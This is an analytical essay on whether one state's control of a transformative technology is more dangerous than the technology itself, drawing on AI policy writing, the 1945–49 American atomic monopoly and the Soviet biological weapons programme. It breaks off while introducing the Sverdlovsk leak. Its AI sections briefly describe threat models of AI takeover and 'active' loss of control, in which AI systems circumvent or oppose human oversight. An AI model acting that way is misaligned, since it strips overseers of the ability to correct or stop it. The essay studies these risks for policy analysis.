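# Whether one state's control of a transformative technology is more dangerous than the technology itself

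## The two dangers and how they can be compared

A technology that could remake economies and armies can do harm in two broad ways. One government, army or small group may gain sole control of it and use that control against everyone else. Or the technology may cause harm itself, through an accident, by escaping human control, or by spreading to so many people that some misuse it. Scientists and politicians have argued over which danger is greater since the atomic bomb of 1945. The argument came up again over molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building objects atom by atom, and is now part of many disputes about artificial intelligence (AI). The answer matters for policy because a government that mainly fears a rival's monopoly usually has a reason to hurry, while one that mainly fears the technology usually has a reason to wait.

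### Definitions

A *transformative technology* is one that can change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, including who holds military power. A weaver who worked at home in England in 1780 could have grandchildren who minded machines in a mill, travelled by train and read about steam gunboats on Chinese rivers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, treat irreversibility as central to the idea. A change counts when no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity meets this criterion, since cutting it off now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. Nuclear weapons meet it too. They changed war and diplomacy far more than the economy, but they count as transformative here because of their effect on military power.

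*Concentration* is control of a transformative technology by one state, one military or a few people within a state, without effective checks. If one family owns a village's only well and employs the only armed men, the danger is what the family can demand for the water, even though the water is good. *The technology's own danger* is harm from accident, loss of control or spread to many users, whoever developed the technology first. If the well carries cholera, the villagers fall ill no matter who owns it.

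The words "without effective checks" matter because a state may lead the world in a technology and still not have concentrated power in this sense, so long as courts, voters or foreign powers can stop its leaders. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, sorts the checks on power into formal ones such as law and elections, hard ones such as money and weapons held by several parties, and soft ones such as access to information. Losing one makes the others easier to lose.

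### What concentration can lead to

Writers on AI and national security worry most that one state will dominate the others. They call the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. An army that wins one war lacks this advantage if the losers can rearm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue its adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence as well. It is very uncertain whether AI could give a state a strategic monopoly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a whole set of demanding technical conditions would have to be met to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level.

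A state can also use this power against its own people. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that automated forces loyal to one person would remove this restraint. So even if a country kept a dangerous monopoly out of foreign hands, the people who run that monopoly could still overthrow the country's constitution.

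Seizure of power at home or abroad would be less alarming if it always wore off. *Lock-in* is the possibility that it might not: a political order becomes so secure that later generations cannot change it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from an organisation that advises people on careers, lists ways in which AI could close the usual exits. Human dictators die, but AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's values. Workers whose jobs machines have taken have no labour to withhold in a strike. And a single world power faces no foreign enemy that might bring it down. (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" in a weaker sense that covers even the survival of the QWERTY keyboard.)

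War can come before anyone has a monopoly. A *preventive war* is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Patell and Guest argue that rivals might attack the United States because they believed it was close to a decisive strategic advantage, even if no such advantage was technically possible. The leader can also attack while its lead lasts, as Bertrand Russell urged during the American atomic monopoly of the 1940s.

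Wars of this sort count here as a harm of concentration, because the prospect of one side gaining or losing sole control of the technology sets them off. Someone could equally count a war fought with terrible new weapons as harm from the weapons, which would make concentration look much less dangerous.

### How the technology itself can do harm

The simplest danger from the technology itself is an accident, where nobody intends the harm. For example, a germ escapes from a laboratory, or a warning system misidentifies a flock of birds as missiles.

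*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first holder to other states, groups and individuals. Most diffusion is welcome, and it is also what ends monopolies. It turns dangerous when one user can do enormous damage. The example that MacAskill and Moorhouse give is an engineered pathogen, a single release of which could kill most people on Earth unless governments had prepared very substantial defences. Simple arithmetic shows why numbers matter. Suppose each of *n* holders has a small chance *q* of using the technology to kill, and each decides separately. The chance that at least one of them does so is

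1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at one in 100,000, five holders produce a risk of about one in 20,000, and a million holders make the event almost certain. In reality, *q* varies between holders and may be much higher for a government at war than for a private citizen, but the risk almost certainly still rises with the number of holders.

The remaining form, loss of control, mostly concerns AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a higher standard, the level of the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The difference matters for concentration. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains that a country might profit from AGI mainly by using it throughout its economy, as happened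 with steam. The first developer would then not necessarily gain a lasting military advantage. The case for a decisive advantage is clearest for superintelligence.

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Loss of control* is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but writers differ widely on how severe it must be to count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A program that repeatedly works around its developers' restrictions, but that they can still switch off, may meet the looser definition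 while falling far short of the stricter one. Two people can therefore give very different odds of "loss of control" only because they define the term differently.

People can also lose control of AI systems that don't resist them. The same paper adopts a distinction between *passive* loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or because competitors do the same, and *active* loss of control, in which the systems circumvent or oppose human oversight.

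### Where the two dangers meet

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems acting for themselves seize lasting control over a country or the world. In a *human takeover*, a few people use AI to seize that control. Both can leave power in very few hands, so *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* places them on one grid. One axis runs from humans to AIs as the winners, and the other runs from deliberate outcomes to emergent ones. This approach has some merit, since real cases may fall between the categories.

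It is useful to separate the two dangers by whether a human still directs the systems. If someone does, the danger is concentration of power, and if the systems act for themselves, the harm belongs to the technology. Reliable alignment would do much to prevent an AI takeover, but it would not stop a would-be dictator who controls an aligned system, because the system would do what the dictator wants.

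A government can gain control at its citizens' expense, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at once, so the total amount of control is not fixed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of business use of language models through programming interfaces in a 2025 count, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many firms together. Market concentration makes such an accident bigger, even if nobody seizes control.

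### Three meanings of "more dangerous"

Claims that one state's control of a technology is "more dangerous" than the technology itself, or the reverse, conflate three questions: which outcome is more likely, which would be worse, and which should guide policy now. For example, a household is more likely to have a burst pipe than a fire, but the fire would be worse. Which one the household should spend its next hundred pounds on preventing also depends on the price of smoke alarms and whether a plumber has already checked the pipes.

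Likelihood makes sense only for a defined event over a defined period. "One state gains a decisive lead in AI by 2040" is a different event from "one state rules the world permanently", and evidence that a state will gain such a lead is not enough to show that it will rule the world permanently.

Comparing the severity of the two dangers also means asking whether the harm would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three extreme outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive and perhaps prosper but never again have a meaningful say in where civilisation goes. Counting deaths would be a poor way to rank these outcomes, because a catastrophe that killed billions might leave survivors able to rebuild, while a comfortable population might have lost its freedom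 for good. But the claim that a loss is permanent needs separate evidence from the claim that it is severe, whether the predicted cause is a thousand-year dictatorship or a runaway machine.

Policy depends on more than how likely and how severe each danger is, so someone can consistently think one danger is worse and spend the next year working on the other. 80,000 Hours, for example, ranks problems by their scale, how few people work on them and how solvable they look. It puts AI takeover at the top of its list, but it also counts AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, partly because it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce it.

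### Expected loss

The standard way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them:

expected loss = probability × severity

Write *C* for harm from concentration and *T* for harm from the technology itself, with *P* for the probability of each and *L* for the size of the loss. The total is then

expected loss = *P*(*C*) × *L*(*C*) + *P*(*T*) × *L*(*T*)

In an invented example, concentration of power has a 10 per cent chance and a severity of 100, so its expected loss is 10. The technology's own danger has a 4 per cent chance and a severity of 300, so its expected loss is 12. Concentration is more likely, but the technology carries the larger expected loss. Actual estimates for AI vary enormously.

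The severity figures are the weak point, since extinction and tyranny have no natural common unit. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a scale that runs from immediate, painless human extinction to the best outcome a morally perfect and cooperative civilisation could produce. Any such scale depends on a moral judgement. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would have to place it below the scale's starting point, and evidence about AI cannot settle whether that is right.

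The two probabilities are also not independent, so when one changes, the other usually does too. Sienicki and Sienicki show that the two expected losses can still be added, provided that no harm is counted twice. But it is a mistake to estimate each danger in isolation and then assume that a policy can lower one without changing the other.

Each danger can affect the other. Developers who fear a rival's monopoly may skimp on testing, which makes accidents and loss of control more likely. An already secure monopoly would relieve that pressure, and 80,000 Hours add that it would keep dangerous capabilities away from most potential misusers and, if one country held all the power, end the risk of war between great powers. But getting to such a monopoly could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful people more willing to gamble. They find it unclear which effect is larger. People who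 suspect that their AI is misaligned also have a reason not to attempt a coup with it, because it might turn on them. Progress on alignment could therefore make human takeovers more tempting.

Suppose a policy of spreading the technology halves the chance of concentration in the example, from 10 to 5 per cent. If nothing else changes, total expected loss falls from 22 to 17. But if the policy also raises the technology's own danger from 4 to 6 per cent, the total rises to 23, and the policy does more harm than good. It is therefore more sensible to compare policies, estimating both probabilities afresh for each, than to rank the two dangers in the abstract.

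### Four policy responses

Four responses recur, whatever the technology.

The argument for racing is that if someone is going to hold a monopoly, it should be the right side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the AI version of this argument, in which a lead of only months might grow until nobody could close it. Critics doubt that the lead would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that rivals can keep catching up if they can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Racing also gives those rivals a motive for preventive war. Patell and Guest sketch ways the United States could weaken that motive by credibly committing not to threaten its rivals' survival. They offer this as one option to weigh against others, not necessarily the best.

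Slowing development allows time to make the technology safer and to build institutions around it. But a country that slows alone may let another country gain a monopoly, so proposals for delay usually call for rivals to slow too and for each side to be able to check that the others are doing so.

Giving many parties access to the technology directly counters the concentration of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain distributed across democratic countries, with many parties able to use the best AI. The drawback is that dangerous capabilities also spread, and the case for accepting this is much weaker for a pathogen than for a computer. As a compromise, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing capabilities widely where that is safe, and elsewhere giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, so that no one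 holder gets far ahead.

Putting the technology under one authority, either an international agency or one government acting for the rest, could end the race and keep the technology out of most hands. That authority would also have a monopoly. Whether this amounted to concentration would depend on the authority's checks, and on whether they kept working once it had no rival. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a world government's constitution, including any mistakes its founders made in it, could last for an extremely long time because there would be no competing states and AI could help preserve it.

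## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a position no other state has ever held. It dropped two on Japan and could then have threatened to use more to stop any other country from building one. People who thought about the bomb early disagreed over whether American ownership was a danger in itself or an opportunity that would soon pass. One of them acted on his view before the first bomb exploded.

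### Hall, Bohr and Russell

Theodore Hall was a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where American scientists designed the bomb. In October 1944, while on holiday in New York, he went to the American Communist Party's offices to look for a Soviet contact. According to *Theodore Hall*, a short biography from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he then gave a military writer for a Soviet newspaper a report on the Los Alamos scientists and on the basic science of the implosion bomb, the type later dropped on Nagasaki. After the war he passed on information about work towards a hydrogen bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

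Hall explained his motive in 1997, in a statement that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*. At nineteen he had worried about what an American monopoly might lead to if a depression followed the war, presumably because hard times could bring an aggressive government to power and no foreign country could restrain it. He admitted no specific act of espionage and said he had meant only to let the Soviets know that the project existed.

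Theodore Hall feared that a depression might make the American government dangerous, so he passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union to end the American monopoly. A second state with the bomb does check the first, but Hall was helping Stalin, who faced no courts or voters and whose government was already dangerous. The depression never came, and Hall could not take the information back. His effect on the date of the Soviet bomb is hard to isolate because other spies, including Klaus Fuchs, supplied similar secrets.

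The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who learned of the bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, wanted the American and British governments to tell the Soviets about it while the three countries were still allies and the bomb was unfinished. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reprints a July 1944 memorandum to President Roosevelt in which he argued that a permanent threat to everyone's security might outweigh any temporary advantage. He expected other industrial countries to build a bomb too, because the project had turned out smaller than its planners expected and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the materials. He thought that only an agreement could prevent a secret arms race, and that governments would open their factories and military preparations to one another only in return for a guarantee of common security. In March 1945 he added that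 approaching the Soviets late might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept.

Roosevelt and Churchill had already turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, a note of September 1944 named after the British code word for the project, they rejected the idea of telling the world and ordered enquiries to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Hall went looking for his Soviet contact the following month.

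Bohr gave no specifics on the stages of his scheme, how it would be verified, or what would happen to existing weapons, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about AI. He also thought that an understanding could hardly fail once everyone had considered the consequences of refusing, which assumed that Stalin would prefer shared safety to a bomb of his own. Still, trying his scheme would have risked little, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

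The British philosopher Bertrand Russell agreed that the monopoly would not last and concluded that the West should use it while it could. According to editors at McMaster University (2019), he argued for forcing a world government into being in an article he wrote in August 1945, before Japan had surrendered. Russell (1946) returned to the subject in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War*, which five American periodicals refused before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it. The Spectator (1947) reported a speech in which he dismissed resolutions to outlaw the bomb as futile. He said inspection might prevent countries from making bombs in peacetime, but only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent it in wartime.

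Scholars still argue over whether this was a call for preventive war. Perkins (1994) distinguishes unconditional calls to attack the Soviets now or soon from conditional calls to attack unless they accept international control of atomic energy, and places Russell in the conditional camp. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, prefers to call it a threat meant to prevent war. Perkins replied that the label hardly matters so long as readers understand the policy. Russell added to the confusion in 1959, when a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated preventive war and he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." The Spectator (1996), which quotes the exchange, dates his change of mind to the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

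Making war conditional on Stalin's refusal makes a moral difference, but it does not make the policy safe. If Stalin had refused, the West would have had to fight the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, or reveal that it had been bluffing. If he had given in, the new world government would have owed its existence to American bombs and faced no rival able to check it. Russell accepted these risks because he thought another great war, fought with atomic weapons, could end civilisation.

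### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

By late 1945 the American government was looking for a way to give up the monopoly without handing the advantage to another country. In November Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator, proposed a plan in stages. In Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, countries would first share scientific information, then accept inspections, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version, and American officials presented it to the Soviets in Moscow in December. In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study the problem. The committee recruited a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public electricity and flood-control agency. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos.

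*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, started from the position that no country could keep an atomic monopoly. It pointed out that competent scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and that the necessary industry was the same industry countries already wanted in order to raise living standards. It added that the United States might fare worse than others in a world full of atomic bombs, because it was historically reluctant to strike first.

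The board unanimously rejected the idea it had started with, a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors. Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so a government could go a long way towards a weapon without breaking any rule. A single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as the accounts and instruments. Few good scientists would want such dreary work. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that ran on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, each country would suspect its neighbours of cheating and so have a reason to cheat first.

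Their alternative was to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do its own research so that nobody could get ahead of it. Countries could still run safer activities, such as research reactors, under licence. This would have made inspection much easier, because any enrichment plant run by a national government would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The plan was feasible because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which left few raw materials to control.

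The Authority would itself have had a monopoly. In case it collapsed, the board proposed spreading the plants across many countries so that no one state would be left holding them all. After a collapse, every major power would therefore have started the next arms race with a plant on its own soil.

The plan's timing favoured the United States. Acheson's committee expected Washington to release its secrets in stages, with bomb design last. It estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year programme. The plan allowed the United States to keep making bombs after the Authority opened and required it to stop only at some later stage.

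### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority and its exclusive right to research atomic explosives, but gave much more attention to punishment. It listed five offences: illegally having or using a bomb, illegally having or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. He therefore wanted to stop the great powers from using their veto under the United Nations Charter to protect an offender from punishment.

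Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own. The two differed on almost every point that mattered.

| Issue | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium and thorium | All parties promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls and penalties work | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
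| Dangerous plants | The Authority manages them | Governments keep them, and a UN committee monitors compliance |
| Violations | Swift international punishment | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
| Veto | None over atomic violations | Applies to all atomic matters |

Each side wanted the other to make the first concession. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would reveal where their uranium was while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could quit halfway through and lose very little. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would destroy their only counterweight to the Soviet army and then rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet cheating. The public quarrel over the Security Council veto was less important than it looked, because war was the only serious penalty for a great power that broke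 the agreement, whatever the voting rules.

According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, the Soviet Union officially complained that negotiations could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others. Bohr had predicted much the same thing. The Soviet Union also expected to lose any vote. A 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the objection that the Authority would be an international trust controlled by the United States through a reliable majority.

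Documents from Stalin's files suggest that a fairer offer might have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary by the historian David Holloway, shows Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, editing Soviet proposals by cable. In November 1946 they added permanent inspection to their public position, after a scientific adviser complained that Moscow seemed to oppose verification altogether. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and said that Stalin had not expected Truman to give up American bombs either.

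Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that on 30 December the Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Because the Soviets could veto the plan in the Security Council, it had effectively failed. American officials refused to compromise. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, says that with their own army going home, they feared the Soviet troops in Europe and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

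### Preventive war as a commitment problem

With no agreement, the United States could either wait for the Soviet bomb or attack to prevent it. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful bargain that both would prefer, even if one government is ruthless. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) treats preventive war as a case where the difficulty is keeping such a bargain. The problem resembles that of two brothers who share a field. The elder is stronger, so he gets most of the crop, and the younger promises to respect this division when he grows up. But nothing will oblige the younger to keep his word once he is as strong as his brother, so the elder may prefer to fight now, even if the promise is sincere.

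As a rough rule, the declining state attacks when its expected loss of position exceeds the cost of war. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, turn this into an exact condition. Country A has a new weapon, country B does not, and they divide something worth 1 in every period. Let *p*₁₀ be A's chance of winning a war while it alone has the weapon, and *p*₁₁ its chance once both have it. War costs the two sides *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ in every later period. B has a probability λ of getting the weapon in any given period, and δ is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period. Rearranged slightly, their condition for war is

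[δ / (1 − δ)] × λ × [(*p*₁₀ − *p*₁₁) − (*c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ)] > 1 − (*p*₁₀ − *c*ₐ)

The left side is the loss A expects from B's new weapon, minus the costs of war. The right side is the extra amount A would get in each period before the weapon arrives if B kept the peace by conceding everything. A will attack only if the shift in power is larger than the two sides' combined war costs and is likely enough to come soon.

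In one of the paper's examples, A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 50 per cent chance later. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period, B has a 20 per cent chance of getting the weapon each period, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If A fights now, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per period. With this discount factor, an endless stream of equal payoffs is worth ten times one period's payoff, so war is worth 8 to A.

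The best peace that B can offer is the whole prize until it has the weapon. After that A can keep at most 0.6 per period, its 50 per cent chance of victory plus the 0.1 that B would concede to avoid a war. That later stream is worth 6. The total value of peace is then

(1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 6) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.4

A attacks because war is worth 8 to it and peace only 7.4, even though B has offered everything it has. If B's chance of getting the weapon is only 5 per cent per period, peace is worth about 8.8 and A accepts it. A attacks once that chance rises above about 11 per cent. If war costs each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, A does not attack at any probability. These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates for 1949.

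In reality, B's chance of success usually rises as its scientists make progress. Bas and Coe show that A may then do best to delay war until B is nearly ready, at the risk of waiting too long. That gives B a strong reason to hide its progress. It also raises a problem for Bohr's proposal of openness, which might have prevented a race if both sides had agreed to stop. If the Soviets had opened their laboratories and kept working, Washington would have known when to strike.

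The theory fits some other cases better than it fits 1949. In the early nineteenth century European traders sold muskets to Maori tribes in northern New Zealand, who used them to kill, enslave or drive out southern tribes that had none. Bas and Coe think the northern tribes attacked partly because they knew the southerners would soon have muskets too. By some estimates these wars reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter. War can even come before anyone has the weapon, if one side is clearly going to get it first. On a disputed reading of the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel attacked Egypt partly because it expected an Egyptian strike on its unfinished nuclear programme. Nobody had a secure monopoly in either case, and the danger came from one side's lead and everyone's expectation that the weapon would spread.

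### Why Washington did not attack

In June 1946, the month of Baruch's speech, Truman wrote himself a note about building up a stock of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin. Bas and Coe, who quote the note, say that senior officials seriously considered a preventive attack.

One explanation is that the United States could not have won a war without unbearable losses. Declassified American figures put its stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In mid-1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. The Soviet Union was enormous, and American intelligence did not know where all the important targets were. Between 1945 and 1948, the Soviets cut their armed forces from more than 11 million people to just under 3 million, while the Americans cut theirs from about 12 million to about 1.5 million. Western planners expected that the Soviet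 army could overrun much of western Europe while the bombing was still under way. The historian Marc Trachtenberg is among those who think these material constraints mattered most.

In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), the political scientist George Quester asked why the United States had left itself so unprepared. It greatly strengthened its forces in only two years after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War, and it could have started doing so in 1946. Quester and Scott Silverstone both think the reasons were largely moral. An unprovoked attack that killed millions of civilians would have gone against what Americans thought their country stood for, and officials doubted that the public would support it.

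Bas and Coe add that American officials thought they had time. The intelligence agencies' consensus was that the first Soviet test would most likely come by 1953, with a small chance of one in 1951 or 1952. They had very little information about the Soviet programme and did not know how far spies had penetrated the American one. Some analysts also believed that the United States had cornered the supply of uranium. The test came in August 1949, much closer to the forecast that Vannevar Bush and his fellow science administrator James Conant had made in September 1944, when they advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

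If officials expected the monopoly to last until 1953, they had no reason to hurry to pay for an army or settle the moral question, which explains their lack of preparation well. But Bas and Coe concede that their model cannot show whether high costs alone would have been enough to prevent an attack. Events in 1950 suggest that costs and scruples mattered a good deal. The United States then had about 300 bombs and the Soviets about five. Nobody could still believe that the Soviet bomb was years away, and some American officials argued for war before the lead disappeared, but Truman did not attack. Victory would not necessarily have solved the problem either, although the model assumes that the winner keeps everything for ever. The victor would have had to occupy or police a ruined country the size of a continent to stop it from trying again.

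### What the bomb could win in a dispute

An atomic monopoly might be valuable even without a war if the possibility of attack made other states give way. The best test came in June 1948, when the Soviet Union, undeterred by the American monopoly, closed the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, to Britain, but these could not carry atomic bombs. Britain and the United States supplied the city by air. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not try to shoot them down, perhaps partly because they feared the bomb. Yet the airlift itself made the blockade pointless by keeping the city fed, and Stalin lifted it in May 1949.

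In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up. Nuclear states got their way about 20 per cent of the time and non-nuclear states about 32 per cent. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective. They argue that a bomb is a poor tool for taking territory, and that using one over a limited demand would do the attacker so much harm that the target has little reason to believe the threat.

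Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 observations of pairs of nuclear-armed states facing each other in a crisis. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals in roughly half of them, and the state with the smaller arsenal in about one in six. Kroenig argues that the stronger side can run a slightly higher risk of nuclear war because it would suffer less in one.

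Both results could be right, because they answer different questions. But Kroenig's 52 observations provide less evidence than 52 independent cases would, because he counts each pair of states once from each side, and a crisis with several participants produces several pairs. The other sample consists of explicit threats, which governments often issue only after quieter pressure has failed, so it may leave out the easiest successes.

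Neither study offers much evidence about the late 1940s. Kroenig includes only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, which excludes the American monopoly, and Sechser and Fuhrmann include only a few threats from those four years. The limited evidence suggests that the monopoly gave the United States less bargaining power than either Hall or Russell supposed. Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded Berlin before he had a bomb. But he avoided open war with the United States, and Bas and Coe, following Trachtenberg, see him as becoming bolder after the first Soviet test, when he approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

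### After the monopoly

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly and started a much larger build-up. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955. Britain, France and China became nuclear powers between 1952 and 1964. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the number of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

Each superpower eventually built a *second-strike force*, nuclear weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used to retaliate. Missiles on submarines were the most secure kind. Deterrence then depended on each government knowing that it could not destroy the other without being destroyed itself, which removed most of the reason for a preventive war. As Hall had hoped, neither side could dictate to the other. But both had to keep thousands of weapons ready to fire, and their leaders might have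 only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack was real.

In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. The United States was keeping armed bombers in the air because a surprise Soviet attack might have destroyed them on the ground. In November 1979 someone at the American air defence headquarters loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. The screens showed a massive Soviet attack, and officers found the error by checking with the radar stations. In September 1983 sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to indicate that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

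## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983 involved weapons that each superpower knew the other had. The Soviet Union also had a large biological weapons programme, despite having promised by treaty not to. A few officials ran it with no effective check from courts, voters, journalists or foreign inspectors. The state did not have a world monopoly, however, because other countries knew the same biology. In April 1979 one of the programme's plants leaked anthrax over the city of Sverdlovsk. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock, that often kills people who breathe in the bacteria but does not pass from person to person.

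### A programme in breach of a treaty

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Britain, which had given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a submission to the US House of Representatives. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, just before signing the treaty. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2014), a review of the standard history, Carus writes that this may have been the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War.

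The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. It employed roughly 65,000 people, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology business. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the programme had a higher secrecy classification than nuclear weapons because it was illegal. Even on the General Staff, probably only a few officers knew of the plan to expand it.

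This secrecy helped the programme's supporters. In the late 1960s some defence officials thought biological weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas credits two men with overcoming their doubts: Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the state to pay for modern genetics, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological warfare. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had only pretended to end their own programme. Few people could contradict him, and Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats.

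Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to pass Moscow false reports that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision, but the history he wrote with Zilinskas leaves open the possibility that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Inspections could have let each government check whether the other had a weapons programme.

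The programme gave Moscow little power over its main rival. A government cannot deter or threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having, and Leitenberg found that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The weapons might have killed enormous numbers of people in a war in Europe or China, but Soviet citizens were the people most exposed to the programme in peacetime.

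### The leak of April 1979

An accident in 1937 had already shown the Soviet government the danger of doing such work near a city. The deputy director of a biological weapons institute outside Moscow unknowingly infected himself with plague during an experiment, travelled into the city and infected two other people. All three died. Officials moved the institute to an island far from Moscow, but in 1949 the army began staffing a new one at Compound 19, a military site in the industrial city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). By 1979 the city had 1.2 million people.

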